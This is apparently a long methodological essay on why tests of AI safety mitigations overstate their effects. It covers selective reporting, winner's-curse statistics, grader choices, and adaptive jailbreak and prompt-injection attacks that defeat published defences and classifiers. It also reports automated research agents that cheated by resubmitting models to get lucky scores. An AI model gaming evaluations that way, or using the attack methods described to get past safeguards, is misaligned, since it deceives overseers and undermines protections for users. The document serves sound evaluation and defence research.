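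If journals keep rejecting null results, a reform that prevents only the small adjustments can increase the average bias, but stopping researchers from discarding whole experiments never does. This matters in AI, where rerunning a test with a new random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) often takes little time or money.

### Chance in tests of AI mitigations

Suppose a team tests 200 prompts with a filter and 200 others without it, and about 20% of attacks succeed without the filter. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the test can reliably detect only a fall of at least 10 or 11 points. If the filter's true effect is 5 points and researchers publish only statistically significant results from tests like this, the average published effect will be nearly 10 points.

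A paired test, which runs the same 200 prompts with and without the filter, is much more sensitive because only the prompts whose outcome changes count. If the filter can block harmful answers but never cause them, six changed outcomes are enough for a significant result. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4 percentage points. Pairing helps less with safety training, which can make some answers better and others worse.

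Pairing can't make up for a very small number of test items. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested an external safety system around Claude Haiku 4.5 on 25 items per benchmark. Successful prompt injections (attacks hidden in material that a model reads) fell from 8% to zero. Across all the items, though, the evolved version of the system fixed three failures and introduced two, and the paper reports that no item-level difference was significant. With only five changed outcomes, no result could have been significant, because even five improvements out of five would have given p = 0.06.

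AI researchers can usually enlarge a test by running more prompts, whereas a behavioural trial has to recruit more people. With 2,000 prompts in each group, the published average for the filter with a true effect of 5 points would be almost exactly 5. Large effects are also hard to explain by luck. With 200 prompts in each group, the effect of the invented filter that cuts attacks from 40% to 4% is almost ten standard errors. If a team tried 1,000 equally good filters and published the luckiest, its measured effect would be too high by only about three standard errors, or roughly 12 points. Readers can check any published result the same way by dividing the effect by its standard error. Selection may account for much of the effect if the ratio is 2 or 3, but other explanations are more plausible if it is 10.

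This check assumes that the prompts are the only source of chance. When a mitigation involves training, results also vary by chance between training runs, and testing on more prompts doesn't reduce that variation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured how training a model to answer consistently changed several kinds of misbehaviour. One version reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, by 27.7% on average. The standard deviation between runs was 28.6%, and reward hacking increased in about a fifth of them. A team that trained only one model could measure its behaviour precisely with a million prompts and still learn little about how well the method works.

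Two studies outside safety show that a single run can be misleading. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study on detecting faked medical images, the best result was 87.0, but the same method averaged 79.3 over three runs, no better than a system that did no learning. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a large effect in one trained copy of a model disappeared in another, even though the researchers had preregistered the test and given it ample statistical power. To estimate the effect of a training method, researchers need to train several models and treat both the models and the prompts as samples.

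### Selection on novelty and on beating a baseline

Statistical significance may not determine whether an AI result is published. Reviewers may care more about whether a method is new and beats existing ones. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of 445 articles on AI benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If authors don't calculate significance, their results probably won't cluster above the significance threshold of 1.96, so the absence of a cluster doesn't show that few results went unpublished.

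This kind of selection can also inflate results. Suppose a new defence is exactly as good as the old one, and its inventors publish only if it does better in their test. The threshold is now zero instead of 1.96 standard errors, so c in the formula becomes −t/s. With the 4-point standard error of the 200-prompt test, published defences would appear to beat the old one by 3.2 points on average. With 5,000 prompts in each group, the average apparent gain would fall to about 0.6 points.

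More prompts don't help if the comparison is unfair. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics faster than standard methods. The new method outperformed the standard one in 76 articles, but 60 of those had used a weak version of the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons with a stronger version, and the standard method did better in seven. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. Physics software is very different from AI safety mitigations, but the choice of comparison matters for them too, as the earlier example of the input filter showed.

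Papers about attacks probably face the opposite selection, since an attack is worth publishing if it often succeeds and a defence if it makes attacks fail. A defence may therefore look stronger than it is in the paper that introduces it, and weaker than it is in the papers that break it. Averaging the results from both kinds of paper wouldn't remove the bias, because the errors may not be equally large. One legitimate reason to give attack papers more weight is that a single reliable attack is enough to show that a defence can fail.

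I know of no direct measurement of this asymmetry.

 

The closest evidence comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreated reported incidents in which AI agents had caused harm and tested five current models on 108 of them. The harm did not recur in 51, including 11 of the 12 that involved prompt injection. This would be expected if people mostly report the most successful attacks. But the models were newer than those in many of the original incidents, so they may have been safer. Each test was also so small that it could have missed a harm rate of 11% to 20%.

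### What is known about unpublished results in AI safety

Measuring how many results go missing requires a list of studies that includes the unpublished ones. Social scientists have had such a list for one programme of survey experiments. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results in that programme were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. Most of the loss therefore happened before any journal could reject the work.

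There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, and attributes this to rejection by reviewers, the time the results take to write up and the few citations they earn. That is plausible, but the paper's evidence of publication bias comes from other sciences. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that an online journal for negative results had seen little recent activity, though a major conference hosts a workshop for them.

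The closest thing to a measurement in alignment research is a pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Navaie checked ten papers against a preregistered list of good practices. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but only one met the standard for complete reporting.

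The sample is only ten papers, so the 95% confidence interval for the share citing independent verification runs up to 27.8%. Navaie also did all the coding alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. The measure misses replications published after a paper, because the paper can't cite them. It also covers only whether others checked the published claims, which is little evidence of how many results stayed unpublished.

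Some null results and failed replications of mitigations are published. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up work by Tice and colleagues, who had trained models partway through their development on documents about AIs behaving well or badly. OpenAI found that the effects of the documents about bad behaviour tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On its more realistic tests, models trained on documents about good behaviour scored much like those trained on documents about bad behaviour.

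Published results on consistency training are also mixed. According to the title of a Google DeepMind paper listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, it helps stop sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, sycophancy rose by 4.2% on average. This later paper used models that already misbehaved, so it doesn't show that the earlier result was a fluke. The review also lists a DeepMind report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a model.

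Some teams also committed to an analysis plan before seeing an unwelcome result. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a preregistered study of groups of AI agents, reports that an instruction meant to encourage protective speech suppressed it in one case and barely changed it in another. The researchers kept these results in the analysis. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a set of defences against disguised attacks and found that none achieved both high safety and high usefulness. The researchers fixed their decision rules before repeating the runs. Smaller failures appear on blogs. For example, in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, boristhebrave (2025) described projects abandoned during a sabbatical.

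These examples show that null results can be published, but not how often they are, because nobody knows how many others went unpublished. The examples may also be unusual, since a failed replication of a well-known method is more newsworthy than a new filter that never worked.

Automated research may make it easier to obtain the full list of methods tried. When humans do the research, readers usually see the winning method and don't know how many others were tried. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception. In its account of the project, Anthropic reports using another model to check about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work for cheating, including cherry-picked results. That is around 160 transcripts per failure. If each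 held one attempt and all the methods were equally good, the best of 160 would beat its true score by about 2.7 standard errors through luck alone. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the strongest methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, on longer conversations and on larger models, and the improvements held up.

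## Finding the choices made within a study after seeing results

Even if every study of a mitigation were available, the reported effect could still be too large because of selection within each study. A paper usually covers a few models, one or two benchmarks and one grader (or judge). The researchers may have tried others and left them out after seeing the scores. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices of this kind. Eight choices, either from that list or similar to ones on it, matter most in tests of mitigations.

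| Choice | How it can inflate the effect | Possible trace in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Reporting only the models on which the mitigation worked | Old or unusual models, or different models in each experiment |
| Prompts | Rewording the instructions or test prompts until the gap widens | Missing prompt text, or no account of earlier wordings |
| Sampling settings | Trying several random seeds, temperatures (how random the answers are) or numbers of attempts | A single run, or settings that differ between conditions |
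| Benchmark | Running many and showing those that improved | A standard benchmark missing, or an unexplained subset |
| Grader | Changing the grader or its instructions after seeing scores | A custom grader with no check against people's ratings |
| Refusals and blank answers | Counting, dropping or retrying them, whichever helps | Totals that don't match the number of prompts |
| Comparison system | Leaving it weak or untuned | Scores for it below those published elsewhere |
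| Costs | Showing only the costs that stayed small | No figure for refusals of harmless requests |

All of these traces can have innocent explanations. An old model may have been the only one the researchers could afford to train.

The instructions given to a grader can greatly change a study's results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one language model grade them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Even the order of models could change. GLM-5 had a higher share than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower share under another (15.0% against 16.8%). If those two models had been one model before and after safety training,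 a researcher could have reported either an improvement or a setback from the same answers.

Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where the measured rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. Zhang had no human ratings to show which version was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 6,442 answers and found that standard judges overstate how often attacks succeed. If the rate without the mitigation is overstated, the mitigation can appear to lower it by more than it does.

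The way researchers count refusals can change the measured effect of a mitigation, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a model responds to 200 prompts with 40 harmful answers, 60 harmless answers and 100 refusals. With the mitigation, it gives 20 harmful answers, 60 harmless answers and 120 refusals. If the researchers count refusals as safe, the harm rate falls from 20% to 10%. If they exclude refusals, it falls from 40% to 25%. They could use the first method to report a 50% relative cut, or the second to report a 15-point absolute cut.

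Random sampling adds another way to get a good result. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that Fraser and colleagues found that safety benchmark results vary surprisingly widely with sampling and trivial changes in procedure.

A mitigation can look much better than it is when a paper leaves out its drawbacks. *SoK* (2026) compared 16 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five defences cut the success rate of harmful requests to zero, but they also refused between 18% and 100% of harmless requests. Without any defence, the model refused 8% of harmless requests, and only 2.5% of harmful ones succeeded. A reader who saw only the success rates for harmful requests would choose some of the least useful systems in the comparison.

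### One experiment run 2,430 ways

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much such choices can change a result. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen earlier (the anchor). The design had 2,430 versions of the experiment, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

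Each version produced a score on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive, with some above 1. A researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, depending on which version they chose.

Testing several models doesn't necessarily prevent selective reporting. With nine models in three families, there can be 27 ways to pick one from each, so a claim that three models from different families all show anchoring may be less robust than it sounds. Vaccaro points out that most of the other possible analyses would lead to a different conclusion.

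Some of the spread is probably real, since models may respond differently to different questions. The simulation is an illustration, and anchoring isn't a safety mitigation, so the range isn't an estimate of how much mitigation studies overstate effects.

Researchers can easily search through versions of a study when each one is cheap to run and many design choices are defensible. Studies of people offer many such choices, but every extra version means recruiting and paying more participants. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to vary. Experiments with AI agents offer many choices, and another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Mitigation tests often use fixed prompts, but researchers still choose the attack, the grader and the number of attempts.

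Choices made after seeing results are hard to find because the paper leaves out the abandoned versions. Publishing the code doesn't reveal them, since it reproduces only the version the researchers kept. The researchers may not think of themselves as searching for a better result. Someone who looks for bugs after a disappointing result and stops after a good one can have a sensible reason for every change and still end up with an inflated effect.

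### The best of 20 equally good variants

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good variants of a filter on 180 prompts each, and the true attack success rate is 20% for every variant. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 3 points. If these errors are independent, they behave like 20 random draws from a bell curve, and the highest of 20 such draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring variant will therefore look, on average, about 3 × 1.87 = 5.6 points better than it is, with a measured attack success rate of about 14.4% instead of 20%.

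Trying 100 variants instead of 20 raises the bias only to about 7.5 points. Using four times as many prompts halves it.

In practice, some variants really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case. If the variants' true effects have a standard deviation of s and each measurement has an independent error of e, the winner's score is too high on average by

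κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is 1.87 for 20 variants. If s and e are both 3 points, the winner appears to beat the average variant by 7.9 points, and half of that lead is real. Testing every variant on the same prompts also helps, because an unusually easy set of prompts flatters them all equally. In Hu and Tang's experiments about half of the error variance was shared among variants, which would reduce the 5.6 points to about 4.

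Testing the winner on new prompts that played no part in the choice removes the bias. Its expected attack success rate on those prompts is the true 20%. The measured rate may still be off, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. This works only if the team reports the new result whatever it is. If they respond to a bad result by trying the runner-up, the new prompts become part of the selection.

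Hu and Tang measured the bias that arises when a program repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps any version that scores better. Their preregistered study used classification and maths questions. When the program chose between versions on 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing on just 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

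The bias tends to be smaller on public leaderboards, which often use larger tests. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks of general ability. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 rises in its top score in 2025.

Companies can also choose their best result before publishing anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model. Submitting several variants could raise the best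 score even when the models were identical.

### Automated search for mitigations

In the automated search described earlier, the agents tried roughly 150 training methods for each alignment failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trying so many biases the best method's score upwards.

The agents ranked their methods on three to five benchmarks per failure, without seeing the test questions. The researchers then compared the top three on another benchmark, hidden from the agents, and chose the best one for further testing. That benchmark was therefore no longer a fresh test of the chosen method, as the paper makes clear. But picking the best of three equally good methods inflates the score by only about 0.85 standard errors on average, or at most 3 points on a test of 200 questions.

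The fresh test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversation and another grades the result. The improvements held up there for almost every failure. They also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

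Much of the effort spent competing at the top of the leaderboard may have been wasted. For two failures, the researchers took methods from different parts of the ranking and ran Petri on them, which scores misbehaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

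The winners did about as well as methods from the middle of the ranking. Their higher benchmark scores may have come from luck or from tuning to those benchmarks. Alternatively, such small models may have been unable to become much safer.

Testing a method on new questions from the same benchmark would not reveal that it transfers poorly to other benchmarks. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On a second prompt-injection benchmark it closed 2% of the gap, and on a third it widened the gap by 12%.

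The agents could also score well by making models refuse more. In a search covering ten failures at once on a 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 on a combined measure. Another method had the highest score, 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that check, the reported improvement would have more than doubled.

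Another check was too weak to support the claim made for it. Anthropic's summary of the project states that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The paper's appendix reports that instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 questions, the test could reliably rule out only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues state that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

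The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' methods for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One of the 26 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, though the researchers excluded it from the reported results.

An earlier Anthropic project had less success with transfer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The best method closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. Both worked on maths, but one failed on code. They also tried a leading idea on a production-scale model, where the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise.

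### When tuning becomes a problem

Trying many versions is a normal part of development, and Vaccaro agrees that a researcher who tries 15 prompts before settling on one has not necessarily done anything wrong. Tuning can also bring large real gains. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments, a prompt-optimising program improved accuracy by 19.2 points on fresh questions. The gain on the 16 questions it had used for selection was 38.8 points, which would have been a bad forecast of its performance on new ones.

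A developer who changes a grader's wording or drops an awkward benchmark after seeing results improves only the reported result, because neither is part of the deployed system. Adjusting a filter's threshold does change what users get, but the reported score can still overstate the filter's effect if it is the score used to tune the threshold rather than one from a fresh test.

Unequal tuning can also make a comparison unfair. Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents could test and revise their ideas for up to 48 hours. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat these figures as a direct comparison.

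### Questions to put to a paper

When a study left out details such as the number of attempts, Ulurmak and Kurban took only a narrower, qualitative claim from it. Readers can do the same when a paper doesn't answer these questions:

- How many versions of the mitigation did the researchers try, and how did they choose the one they reported?
- Does the headline number come from prompts that played no part in that choice?
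- Why did they use these models, benchmarks and sampling settings, and do they report every one they tried?
- Did the same grader score both conditions, and did anyone check it against people's ratings?
- How did they count refusals, blank answers and failed runs?
- Did the comparison system get as much tuning as the new one?
- How often does the mitigation refuse harmless requests, and was the test large enough to detect an increase?

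## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Some people try to defeat a mitigation by changing what they send until something works. Participants in nudge trials rarely do anything similar. A patient may ignore a vaccination reminder, but has no reason to spend weeks looking for a way around it.

Most tests of defences use a fixed set of attacks, often collected before the defence existed. The success rate on that set estimates how often the defence will stop people who copy known attacks. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes against the particular defence, usually over many attempts. Its success rate estimates how often determined people will get through once they have had time and money to work on it. Developers mostly need the first rate to forecast everyday misuse, but they need the adaptive rate to decide whether to rely on a filter when a single successful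 attack could be catastrophic.

### Twelve defences tested again

Attacks can succeed far more often once they are adapted to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They tuned automated attacks to each defence and held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Against most of the defences, the attack success rate exceeded 90%.

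Against two defences that give the model extra or repeated instructions, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. MELON, which runs the model a second time to check its actions, failed against 76% of attacks when the attacker did not know its design and 95% when the attacker did. If 96% of attacks succeed despite a defence, the defence lowers that attacker's success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

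The gap looks like poor transfer more than luck, since the old fixed attacks would probably give similar low rates again.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers as much computing power as they needed, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. This is the right way to test whether a defence can be broken, but it doesn't show how difficult that is. Human contestants also did better than automated search, collectively succeeding in every case in a subset where the search succeeded in 69%.

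### Defences for web agents

Attacks can succeed with far fewer attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The attacker could test at most 10 versions of each malicious page. Averaged across defences, 91.87% of attacks succeeded on agents that see only screenshots and 91.99% on agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

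Adaptation accounts for only a small part of those averages. On fixed pages not tuned to any defence, the same defences failed 78% and 81% of the time on average, and most were barely better than no defence. Adaptation made a large difference mainly against defences that had worked on the fixed pages.

| Defence | What the agent sees | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
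| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

In every other case the rate rose by 7.3 points or less. Several of the defences had cut attack success to nearly zero on an older benchmark with more obvious attacks, so an ordinary change in inputs defeated them. Researchers need to try new fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones to tell whether a defence failed because the inputs changed or because the attacker adapted.

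Zhang and colleagues ran each selected page three more times after the search, so luck during the search did not inflate the success rates. They also reused the pages, without further tuning, on two other models with the same defences, and average success rates were between 84% and 95%. Many attackers can therefore use pages that one person developed, without experimenting themselves.

Retraining one detector on the attack pages cut the pages' success rate from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1%. The comparison used fixed attack pages, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

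### A defence that limits permissions

Filters and safety training depend on a model recognising an attack. Another approach limits what an agent may do, whether or not the model recognises the attack. A rule outside the model could, for example, block payments to unknown accounts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence, Progent, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an adaptive attack against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had found success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

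This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, used against a small model. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that tailoring it to Progent made it less persuasive to the agent. They did not run it on an undefended agent, so the 2.6% success rate doesn't show how much Progent helped. If the tailored attack would have succeeded 5% of the time without Progent, the defence lowered its success rate by only 2.4 percentage points.

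The protection also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Fixed rules are still plausibly harder to get around than a detector, since the attacker has to reach the goal using permitted actions. A test with the resources that Nasr and colleagues used would be much better evidence.

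### Anthropic's classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Few safeguards have as long a public record as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. The results below come from *Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and, for the last row, from Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

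| Date | Test | Attackers' effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Paid bounty on a prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| By February 2025 | Internal test of a revised version | 10,000 machine-written prompts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| February 2025 | Public demonstration | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| By January 2026 | Attack testing of the second generation | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |
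| April to October 2026 | Bounties compared with an automated attacker, on three generations of production classifiers | Weeks or months for people, 24 to 48 hours for the machine | Machine did better in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in one |

These rows don't form a trend, because the classifiers, the questions and the definition of success all changed. The 2024 prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so nobody could have deployed it as it was. The second generation refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live use.

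Chance could explain why nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private test (first row) but someone did in the public one (third row). If 1 in 339 people can find one, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of containing nobody who can. The length of the test also mattered. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public demonstration, but four participants did in the last two, so the defence would have appeared unbroken if the demonstration had ended after five days.

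The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that participants in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, then found more severe ones within two days, so the bounty results had partly reflected the participants' limits.

Classifiers can also fail because they are switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were inactive for about 133 million exchanges with contractors. Even skilled attacks on a working classifier would not have revealed this.

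### What ordinary misusers achieve

One objection to adaptive tests is that they overstate what most misusers achieve, since few will spend weeks on the problem. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block some unsophisticated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* points out that its public demonstration was easier than real misuse because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

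Jailbreaks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. Anvil runs on Claude with the safeguards off. When Anthropic turned them on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, so an outsider could not simply have used the public version of Claude in the same way.

The objection is right about the average misuser. Suppose 950 of 1,000 misuse attempts copy known attacks, and a filter cuts their success rate from 40% to 2%. The other 50 come from people who adapt, and the filter cuts their success rate only from 96% to 90%. Successful attempts fall from 428 to 64, or by 85%. A test with only known attacks would have shown a 95% reduction, and a test with only adaptive attacks would have shown 6%. But adaptive attempts now account for 45 of the 64 successes, and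 the people making them may well include the most dangerous misusers.

That mix can change quickly once someone shares a working method. Anvil also tends to succeed more often when it runs on a stronger model, so anyone with a model subscription may soon be able to carry out attacks that now require an expert. Anthropic expects that it may have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bounties can simulate.

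### Success at a given budget

Adaptive attackers' success rate means little unless readers know how much effort the attackers made, so researchers should report it at several stated levels of effort, with and without the mitigation. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in which prompt injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These results include no comparison without the safeguards.

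The later figures cannot be calculated from the first. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. Some targets are presumably much harder than others, so extra attempts help the attacker less than this calculation implies.

The number of attempts is only one part of an attacker's budget. Prize money and access also matter. Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 in its first bug bounty to $25,000 in the one described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Skill may matter most. With similar budgets, Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75 of 124 protected hacking tasks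 (60%), and Anvil completed 118 (95%).

Researchers can also report how much effort an attacker needs. Given enough messages, Anvil completed the great majority of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, so a success rate measured with that many messages would show almost no effect. But the safeguards meant it needed up to 28 times as many messages. This could stop someone with little money, or someone whose account the developer is likely to close, but not a well-funded team.

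智东西 gives figures of all these kinds for one safeguard, a set of classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning.

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed to succeed in half its sessions, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success of extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
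| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The improvement was a 99% cut on the fixed attacks and roughly three times as much work for an adaptive attacker. In live traffic, the cut was 56% on one model and 100% on the other, but Anthropic introduced other protections in the same period, so the classifiers may not have caused the whole reduction.

Preregistration doesn't make a weak set of attacks stronger. A team could register a list of 500 old attacks, run them all as planned and report that 2% succeeded. The result wouldn't be cherry-picked, but it would still poorly predict what happens when attackers adapt. A strict plan could even make the test worse by forbidding the attackers to change their approach. It is better to register the attackers' budget and let them choose the attacks.

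## Comparing test inputs and outcomes with those of deployment

Most people never try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, but a mitigation can still work less well for them than it did in testing. They may ask about subjects that the test left out, paste in a whole codebase or write in Portuguese. A developer can often find and measure these differences before release, but doing so is much harder when attackers adapt.

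### A procedure for comparing test and use

An evaluator can start with a description of the intended use and, if possible, a random sample of real conversations. The evaluator can then go through the features below and note how common each kind of input is in the test and in real use.

| Feature | What to compare | How a difference can weaken the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and wording | Subjects, phrasing and where the prompts came from | A filter may recognise the style of its training prompts better than their harmfulness |
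| Length and turns | Size of inputs and number of messages | A long input can dilute a harmful request, and a model that refuses at first may give in later |
| Languages | Share of each language | Training data may contain few examples in some languages |
| Tools | Web pages, emails and tool descriptions that the model reads | A filter may be unable to process them |
| Surrounding filters | Other safeguards already running | They may already stop what the new mitigation stops |
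| Model version | The exact model and settings | A threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next |
| Outcome | What the test counts and what people care about | The harm may happen anyway by another route |

An overall average can hide a weakness, as with the hypothetical filter that did well on blunt requests but badly in long conversations. If the test has enough cases of each kind, evaluators can calculate the mitigation's effect on each kind and weight the results by how common that kind is in real use. If the test has too few cases of some kind, they should collect more and run them before release.

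When OpenAI tried out a model that works on its own for long periods, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI, too, recommends that tests match the distribution and length of the tasks in real use.

### New topics and wording

Filters often do worse on prompts unlike the ones their developers used. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. These figures cover both harmful and harmless prompts. The paper's totals imply that the filter caught about 90% of the harmful prompts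 in the public set and between 29% and 36% of those in the new set.

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 57 points. One possible cause is contamination, meaning the filter's training data included the public prompts or close copies. If so, 91.0% overstates the filter's performance even on new prompts of the same kind.

But the new prompts also differed in kind. The public ones tended to ask openly for something harmful, such as a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Many of the new ones looked like ordinary work. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. Rewording the public prompts without changing what they ask for would be a useful further test. A filter that had memorised the prompts should do worse on the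 reworded versions, while one that does poorly only on requests disguised as work should not.

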